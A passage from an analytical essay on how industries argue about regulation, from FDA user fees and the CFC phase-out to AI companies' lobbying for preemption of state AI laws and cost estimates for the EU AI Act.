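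A less public-spirited motive is to burden rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that every industry with enough political power will use the state to keep competitors out. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks.

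Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists this among his overclaims. His view does not easily explain the drug law of 1962 or REACH, since the industries fought both. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who had criticised the 1962 law. Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety overall and still favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales.

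Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explains how private and public motives can support the same law. Baptists want bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays for moral reasons, which makes the law respectable. Bootleggers want them closed because they can then sell more illegal alcohol. Yandle's example is a good reason to check who profits from a popular rule, but someone's profit doesn't show that the rule is bad, since closing bars on Sundays could still reduce drinking.

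The same suspicion arose over methane. Some oil executives accused the largest companies of supporting federal rules to "cull the herd" of smaller competitors, but people at the companies that backed the rules denied it to Drahos. The accusation is economically plausible. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of corporate lobbying on climate policy, finds that companies with low adjustment costs can gain market share from a rule that raises everyone's costs.

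The remaining motive is hedging, or supporting a mild rule for fear of a harsher one. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge*, predicts a company's strategy from whether a rule would help or hurt the company and how strong the pressure to regulate is. A company that expects to lose money opposes the rule when the pressure is low and hedges when it is high. One that expects to gain supports the rule when the pressure is high and tends to stay out of the debate otherwise.

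In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to create a national carbon market, in which companies would trade a limited number of permits to emit greenhouse gases. American Electric Power and Duke Energy supported the plan, although they generated 84% and nearly 70% of their electricity from coal. They had good reason to expect some form of regulation, because the EPA had said it would regulate greenhouse gases if Congress did not. Duke's chief executive had explained the reasoning in 2005, saying that when a parade forms, a company can be trampled or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". The two companies' support also depended on receiving most of their permits free.

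### The drug user-fee bargain of 1992

By the early 1990s, the FDA was taking about two and a half years to review a new drug. Drug companies and patient groups, particularly AIDS activists, wanted faster decisions, and the FDA needed more reviewers. Companies had long resisted paying for them because they feared that Congress would cut the agency's public funding by the same amount. They agreed once Congress reserved their payments for drug reviews, to supplement public funding, and the FDA accepted deadlines.

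Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid a fee for each application and annual fees for their products and factories. The FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a major improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months, later reduced to ten, for others. The FDA can meet these deadlines by either approving or rejecting a drug.

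The fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. But if the agency missed them, it would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers. Before each renewal, the FDA sets out in a "commitment letter" what it will do in return for the fees. In one recent letter, it promised new kinds of meetings with companies and more than 200 additional staff, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Each renewal therefore gives the industry a chance to ask for more, as chemical companies hoped to do with the EPA's fees in 2026.

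The agency has also become more dependent on industry fees. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. According to the National Academies, fees made up 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre in 2006. By 2014 they paid for more than 60% of its spending on drug review, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a publication of the campaign group Public Citizen.

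The bargain is a good test of the fifth premise because it aimed to shorten the delays that critics blamed on the 1962 standard of proof, while leaving that standard in place.

### Approval times after the bargain

Reviews became much faster. The table combines figures from KFF Health News; *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, by the US government health research agency AHRQ; and *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians.

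| Measure | Before or around the start of fees | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average review (AHRQ) | 31 months (1990–92) | Under 17 months (1996–2001) |
| Average review (KFF Health News) | 33 months (1991) | 19 months (2001) |
| Median approval time (*U.S. Food and Drug Administration*) | 29 months (1987) | 17 months (first two years of fees) |

Each measure fell by 40% or more. As Olson points out in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, companies could start selling earlier in the life of their patents. American patients also got new medicines sooner, and the drug lag largely disappeared. In the 1980s companies launched only 2–3% of new drugs first in the United States, but by 1998 the share was 60%. The FDA's approval rate also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. This could mean that companies submitted better applications or that reviewers became more lenient.

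### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe

The economist Mary Olson studied 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious adverse reactions to them within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths. Olson found that shortening a review by ten months was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. These reports do not prove that the drugs caused the harm, and they leave out patients who benefited from earlier access.

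After Olson accounted for review speed, the fees themselves had little association with adverse reactions. This is evidence against the suspicion that reviewers were lenient with the companies that paid them. It also suggests that faster reviews paid for with public money would have carried much the same risk.

Faster approval can also increase risk by making Americans the first to use a drug. In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, Olson found that drugs with a longer history of use abroad caused fewer problems after American approval. When the United States waited, doctors elsewhere discovered some of the dangers first. The old drug lag therefore had a benefit for American patients, though it left some of the risk to patients in other countries.

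The deadlines may have created a further danger. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month its chances had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to ten, approvals in the tenth month increased. These patterns are hard to explain except by the deadlines.

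Carpenter and colleagues then examined drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that such a drug would later need a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds that it would leave the market for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The researchers suggest that reviewers rushed the final stage, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff had expressed the same worry in a 2003 government survey.

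The evidence on safety is much weaker than the evidence on timing because it depends on few drugs. Daniel Carpenter had published a similar study in March 2008 and corrected it that July after the FDA found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures: severe safety problems affected 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is:

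88 × 15% ≈ 13 drugs

226 × 5% ≈ 11 drugs

Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. Errors of that size matter because only about two dozen drugs were in question.

The FDA rejected the conclusion. Its own count, reported in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but too few to be statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the question with corrected data and more control variables, and found no robust or significant link. The FDA was defending its own record, but its objection about missing variables is reasonable, since drugs that reviewers approve at the last moment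 may differ from those they approve quickly. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of new drugs withdrawn was about the same before and after 1992.

Even a real increase in risk could be worth accepting. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an economic study of the fee laws, estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its "extreme upper bound" for the harm is about 56,000 years, so the estimated benefit is at least three times the harm:

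180,000 ÷ 56,000 = 3.2

The study measured benefit and harm differently. It calculated the benefit by converting economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients who survived. It based the harm on drugs that companies later withdrew, which leaves out side effects from drugs that stayed on the market. But the gap between the two is wide enough that the fee laws probably did more good than harm. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the laws may have had a net benefit.

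Patients can benefit from a quick review of priority drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research that the FDA was twice as likely to revise the labels of these drugs after approval as those of other drugs. But their median benefit was 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, or about nine weeks, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. Most of this difference arises because the FDA gives priority review to drugs it expects to help patients more, which is also a reason to review them first.

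The fifth premise therefore fails as an argument against requiring proof of effectiveness, because paying for more reviewers removed much of the delay and kept the requirement. But some of the fees should have gone to monitoring the safety of approved drugs from the start, since faster approval makes monitoring more necessary. The law did not let the FDA spend the fees this way until 2002, and the National Academies found that the growth in staff had served mainly to shorten reviews.

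### Accelerated approval and unfinished trials

In 1992 the FDA also introduced accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug after showing that it affects a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood. It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have taken this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

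Accelerated approval resembles the user-fee bargain, except that the company promises to prove the drug's benefit in a later trial instead of paying a fee. The FDA has trouble enforcing the promise because a company that is already selling the drug has less reason to hurry, and may lose a profitable product if the trial fails. Patients may also be unwilling to join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

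*Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, which examines the drugs approved in 2020, doubts that the FDA can ensure that companies finish these studies on time. In 2022 government inspectors counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, of which 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. At least one trial was overdue in 35 of those cases:

35 ÷ 278 = 13%

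Most companies were therefore not late, but some of the overdue drugs had been on sale for years.

The most controversial case is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it removed a protein from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found no convincing evidence that it helped patients. Biogen had until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug and the trial in 2024.

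Some patients whom faster approval was meant to help later regretted it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said that campaigners and regulators had let toxic drugs onto the market "without obtaining rigorous data on their clinical efficacy". In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug whose trial fails. These changes preserve early access but make it harder for companies to avoid completing the trials they promised. Congress could have made them 30 years earlier with little harm to innovation.

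### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's supply, called the theory unproven. But it promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

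The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When the EPA considered wider limits in 1980, DuPont and other companies formed an alliance to oppose them. DuPont had been looking for substitutes but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate further. The lack of wider limits held back new products, because the leading substitutes would have cost more than CFCs and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

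The prospect of regulation returned in the mid-1980s. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments were negotiating under a new United Nations convention, and a legal settlement required the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs. In September 1986 the industry alliance said it would support a worldwide limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont then called for a limit on worldwide emissions, and said it could supply substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them.

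This support depended on an international agreement. American producers had lost most of their spray-can market in 1978 while European competitors kept theirs, and they did not want Congress to act alone again. The condition served DuPont's interests, but it also made the policy more effective, because CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont changed its position for commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and DuPont could hope for higher profits from substitutes that few competitors knew how to make. European producers suspected this motive at the time. But DuPont had known about the main substitutes for years, and its British rival ICI began selling one of them at about the same time. Substitutes explain why DuPont could afford a limit on CFCs, but the fact that it expected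 regulation better explains why it asked for one in 1986 and not in 1980.

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted going further, and in early March 1988 its chief executive told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont then announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty, and by 1996 rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production.

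The world has since phased out about 99% of the substances that the treaty controls. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. People did not have to give up refrigerators or air conditioning. But some of the substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, and producers resisted phasing them out early. Others are strong greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

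The treaty supports critics of the fifth premise, because its gradual phase-out protected the ozone layer without the loss that an immediate ban would have caused. DuPont's help was valuable, but it came 12 years after the first warning and only when the company expected limits anyway.

### Five questions about an offer of support

Lawmakers can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask questions that have observable answers:

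1. What would the company do anyway?
2. What does it gain?
3. Does its support survive if lawmakers refuse the condition?
4. Do its trade groups lobby the same way?
5. What does it do after the law passes?

A company that already meets a standard gives up little by supporting it. Several large oil companies had cut their methane leaks before they backed federal rules, and a trade association official told Drahos that this made the rules "an easy thing to support". Their support was still useful, because a law also binds competitors that have done nothing. But lawmakers have little reason to reward such a company with concessions, since a rule without concessions would do it little harm.

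The source of a company's gain matters more than whether it gains. Under the proposed US carbon market, the utility Exelon expected a net gain equal to 36% of its operating income. It generated over 90% of its electricity from nuclear power, so it would have profited from the law's intended effect of making clean electricity more valuable. Free permits would have compensated coal-burning utilities for most of their costs. The permits may have been a reasonable concession to get the bill passed, but they would not in themselves have reduced emissions.

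When lawmakers refuse a condition that a company attaches to its support, the company's response can show how much it fears the alternative. In 2007 American carmakers lobbied for a lower fuel-economy target for light trucks and more time to comply. Congress refused, and required an average of 35 miles per gallon by 2020. Four years later the same companies publicly backed a target of 54.5 by 2025. They were in a weak position by then, because General Motors and Chrysler had needed a government rescue and California was threatening to set stricter rules. If a company does withdraw its support, lawmakers still have to judge the condition on its merits, because it may improve the regulation, as DuPont's condition improved the ozone treaty.

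Trade groups often do the lobbying that their members would rather not do in public. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition in favour of the carbon market, but stayed in the American Petroleum Institute while it worked to undermine the bill. The utilities Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed regulating greenhouse gases. But membership alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Companies need their associations on many other issues, and some told Drahos that they stayed in order to change the group's position. Whether a company publicly disagrees with its association when their positions conflict is better evidence.

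A company's later conduct is the best evidence of whether its support was strategic, but it comes too late to help with the original decision. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to fade when political pressure fades. American Electric Power, which had backed the carbon market, opposed the Obama administration's plan to limit emissions from power stations while it still generated 70% of its electricity from coal. General Motors supported the Trump administration's attempt to relax the fuel-economy target, then withdrew that support shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election.

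Support can also become more sincere once companies have invested in complying. Dominion cut coal from 47.5% of its electricity generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017. In 2016, Dominion and nine other utilities went to court to defend the plan that American Electric Power opposed, because the plan would have given them an advantage over competitors that still relied on coal.

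## Claims that AI rules will slow innovation

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and it received 10,068 comments. Several of the largest AI companies argued in their comments that regulation would slow innovation. They said US states were producing a patchwork of laws that would burden start-ups and benefit China. Some asked Congress for preemption, so that national law would displace the state laws.

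### A patchwork of state laws

OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and called them a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". It proposed a "purely voluntary" federal partnership that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable kind. Google asked the federal government to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on developing such models.

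Counting bills exaggerates the burden, because most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law:

131 ÷ 1,134 = 12%

The state laws that pass also tend to differ rather than conflict. For its article *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, asked supporters of preemption for two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a contradiction. Colorado requires some companies to keep hiring data, and California lets people have their data deleted but exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

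Differences between state laws still cost companies money. Lawyers have to read every definition, and a company that follows the strictest law everywhere lets one state make policy for the whole country. This is a good argument for a single national law. OpenAI's proposal went further by replacing binding state rules with a voluntary programme. Under the fifth premise, that no other rule would protect as well at a smaller loss, OpenAI would have to show that the voluntary programme protects people about as well as the state rules do.

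### Losing to China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called this a "Sputnik moment" in an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), and said the United States could not compete with a patchwork of state laws. The argument that regulation helps Chinese competitors predates DeepSeek's model. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had already lobbied for. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

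OpenAI argued more specifically that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they disadvantage only the American ones. This is plausible for rules on developing models, especially when anyone can download a Chinese model for free. The argument is much weaker for rules on using AI. For example, a law against discriminatory hiring software binds an American employer whether the software runs on an American or a Chinese model.

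China also regulates AI. Obsolete notes that Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams in June 2025, and that strict rules had not stopped Chinese companies from catching up. At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, some witnesses used China as a warning against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes DeepMedia's head, who cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". China might have caught up faster without its rules, so its progress doesn't prove that rules are harmless. But anyone who says that a rule will make America lose its lead needs to estimate the delay it would cause, and OpenAI's proposal on preemption contains no such estimate.

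### Evidence in public comments

In *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka used a language model to sort the comments submitted to the government on the Action Plan, and read 45 of them closely. They found that industry generally favoured light regulation, but companies had different priorities. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firms stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM emphasised trust and documentation more, though IBM wanted impact assessments to be voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the main company to emphasise safety.

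The study contrasts industry with "civil society", but its civil society category covers 97% of the comments it kept, including those from private individuals, trade associations and banks. Many of the individuals were angry about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, an issue that has little to do with safety rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence on AI policy. The most common justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers had chosen 25 of the articles because they dealt with such influence. Among the other 75, all from Reuters, 13% contained the claim. The study did not test whether the claim is true.

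*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing it. The study counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Its results imply that, at the same typical length, a business's comment would cite about four sources, a trade association's seven, a civil society group's nine and a university's almost ten. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did.

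Tran and colleagues did not check whether the sources supported the claims, and a company can know its own costs without citing anybody. But it can also document those costs. The first premise, that a rule will cost about what industry says, needs that documentation, and businesses offered regulators less of it than every other kind of organisation. The results also count against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments.

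### The ten-year ban on state laws

The idea of suspending state AI laws appears to go back to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium". A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote.

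Congress has often replaced state laws with a national standard, for instance on trucking and food labels, but the proposed ban on state AI laws included no such standard. The ban went further than most of the companies had requested in their comments on the Action Plan, since even OpenAI and Google wanted some national framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". OpenAI's Sam Altman did not endorse the ban outright, but said that a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess".

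To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding. A state that took any of the new money and regulated AI would have risked its share of a $42.5 billion programme. This put the most pressure on poor, rural states. Montana's share of the programme equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, also criticised Cruz for dropping the House bill's exemption for criminal laws.

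Opponents focused on the protections people would lose. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, warned that the ban would override laws against sexual deepfakes, AI phone scams and software that helps landlords set discriminatory rents. The fourth premise, that the lost products are worth more than the harm prevented, was weakest here, because few people would miss the products that such laws restrict. A late compromise shortened the ban to five years and tried to exempt child-safety laws, but it failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost.

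### Preemption by other means

The industry sought preemption again that autumn, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband money. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its own proposal that preemption requires an act of Congress.

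In January 2026 a coalition led by the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress to temporarily preempt state AI laws. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that preemption would strengthen innovation, competition and national security. On 20 March the White House published a framework for legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has not enacted one, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the closest House bill, are rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. States have continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" and asked for a veto.

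Both sides have spent heavily on this dispute. Lobbying on AI in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), although companies also lobby on chips, energy and government contracts. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

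The argument from innovation has therefore persuaded the White House but not Congress or many of the states.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure in the American debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 to 2035, enough to pay every adult citizen $2,500. S&P Global (2025) repeated the figure in its coverage of the debate.

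The smaller part of the estimate is a saving on government contracts. The government spent about $126 billion on consultants, lawyers and similar contractors in 2024, from which CCIA projects about $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would increase its use by 20%:

15% × 20% = 3%

$1.3 trillion × 3% = $39 billion

The larger part is tax revenue, which CCIA calculates in three steps:

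1. It takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035.
2. It spreads this gain over the decade, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.24 trillion.
3. It assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the additional output in tax:

$3.24 trillion × 17.3% = $561 billion

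Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but CCIA wrongly attributes the entire gain to preemption in its table, as if AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 while state laws remained in force. In the text, CCIA makes a slightly weaker claim, that without preemption adoption would "likely slow significantly" and most of the domestic benefits would come after the ten-year period. It cites no measurement of such a delay.

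If half of the gain would happen anyway, the tax revenue from preemption also falls by half:

$561 billion ÷ 2 = $281 billion

$281 billion + $39 billion = $320 billion

CCIA could also have used the same assumption in both parts. If preemption increased the gain from AI by 20%, as in the calculation for contracts, it would bring in $112 billion in tax.

| Assumption about preemption | Tax revenue | Contracts | Total |
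|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the whole gain from AI (CCIA) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Produces half of the gain | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
| Adds 20% to the gain | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |

Even the $151 billion estimate depends on the 20% figure, for which CCIA gives no evidence. CCIA's total also depends heavily on which forecast it uses. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later total is more than twice as high, mainly because CCIA counted $3.24 trillion of additional output instead of $1.2 trillion. Neither total subtracts the harm that state laws prevent.

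Researchers could get better evidence from the Census Bureau's regular survey of whether American businesses use AI. They could compare similar firms in states with and without a particular law, before and after it took effect. If AI use grew more slowly in the states with the law, that would support CCIA's assumption. Records of which products companies withheld from a state, or how much they spent complying with its law, would also help. Researchers would have to study laws on business uses of AI separately, because a ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, gives an accounting firm no reason to avoid AI.

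### Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

Most of the cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. Consultants led by Andrea Renda, who later studied how the Commission assesses innovation, calculated the cost for an AI system worth €170,000. A company that did none of the required work already would have to spend about €29,000:

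€29,000 ÷ €170,000 = 17%

The Commission's estimate was lower, partly because it expected companies to do some of this work even without a law. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, together about 5–9% of the system's value.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the think tank ITIF, announced that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Renda and two colleagues replied that the Center had misused their figure. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies starting from nothing, but the Center had applied it to AI investment in general. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If spending followed the same proportions, the Center's total would shrink to:

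€31 billion × 5% = €1.6 billion

€31 billion × 15% = €4.7 billion

The Commission's percentages may be too low, however. The appliedAI Institute in Munich later examined 106 business uses of AI and classified 18% as high-risk, but could not classify another 40%. If all the unclear cases were high-risk, the cost would be:

€31 billion × 58% = €18 billion

The 2021 estimates also leave out the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because lawmakers added those rules later. Nobody can compare these forecasts with the actual cost of the high-risk rules, because companies do not have to follow those rules yet.

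### The campaign for delay and the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a pause as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

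The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission also proposed extending some of the relief for small firms, such as simpler paperwork, to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

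Birhane and colleagues criticise the Commission for adopting industry's call for simplification before the Act had fully taken effect. The timing supports their criticism, since the Commission had no measured costs to justify the change. But the companies had one very good argument, which was that the European standards bodies were late with the standards that translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Without these standards, a company had to guess what would count as compliance and might have had to redo the work. Waiting for them could achieve the same protection at a lower cost, although job applicants and borrowers must do without it for another 16 months.

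The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules begin to apply, unless their makers significantly change the design. The delay therefore gives companies more time to release exempt systems, while later competitors must comply. This grandfathering counts against the second premise, that a weaker rule leaves new products freer. It may also discourage companies from improving exempt systems, because a significant design change would end the exemption.

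### Effects on investment and product releases

Europe attracts far less AI investment than the United States, and critics often blame regulation. The AI Act may have widened the gap, but it cannot have created it, because the gap is older than the Act. A 2018 European Commission paper put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

Some AI products have reached Europeans late. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world, because the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta held back its AI assistant in 2024 after a dispute with the same regulator and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple delayed several AI features and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. These delays did disadvantage users, but they lasted months rather than years.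 They resulted from privacy and competition law, so repealing the AI Act would not have prevented them.

The strongest evidence that regulation reduced the number of products also concerns privacy. The economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, led about a third of the apps to leave the market and halved the number of new ones. They estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

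This estimate is good evidence for the third premise, that a rule's cost will mean fewer useful new products, and it shows that a broad digital law can have a large effect. It does not show whether the law was worthwhile, because it leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained. An AI developer also differs from someone who writes a free app at home and may abandon it as soon as it brings a legal expense.

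### Burdens on start-ups

Start-ups have the best case against some AI rules. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that large companies can assign lawyers and engineers to each new state law, while some start-ups do not have even one full-time lawyer. Engineers who adapt a product to a state law have less time to improve it. According to Carvão and colleagues, True Ventures, another venture capital firm, told the White House that compulsory assessments of an algorithm's effects were a "gut punch to startups". Both firms profit when start-ups do well, but the economic argument is sound. The chemicals law REACH also cost small producers much more per kilogram than large ones.

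The AI Act contains a similar fixed cost. Developers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Renda's team estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000–330,000. For a company with annual sales of €10 million, that is:

€193,000 ÷ €10 million = 1.9%

€330,000 ÷ €10 million = 3.3%

A company with sales of €1 billion would pay about 0.02–0.03% of that. Many makers of medical devices and machinery already have the necessary procedures because other laws require them, so the full cost falls mainly on young software firms. The final Act reduces this cost by letting companies adapt the procedures to their size and letting the very smallest use a simplified version.

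In 2022 the appliedAI Institute and several start-up associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the EU's proposed AI Act. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. The firms were responding to a draft that they had an interest in softening, and they could say they were considering leaving without committing to it. About a third expected their products to count as high-risk, at least twice the share the Commission had assumed, so many of them may have been planning for duties that they would never have.

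How much an AI law burdens start-ups depends on which developers it covers. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so hardly any start-up has to comply with them. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, as passed, applied to developers of any size. Exempting small developers from such a law altogether would be risky, because a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether the faulty software came from a start-up or from Microsoft. Ready-made standards and free templates would lower the fixed cost of compliance without removing applicants' protection.

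## AI companies' conditional support for regulation

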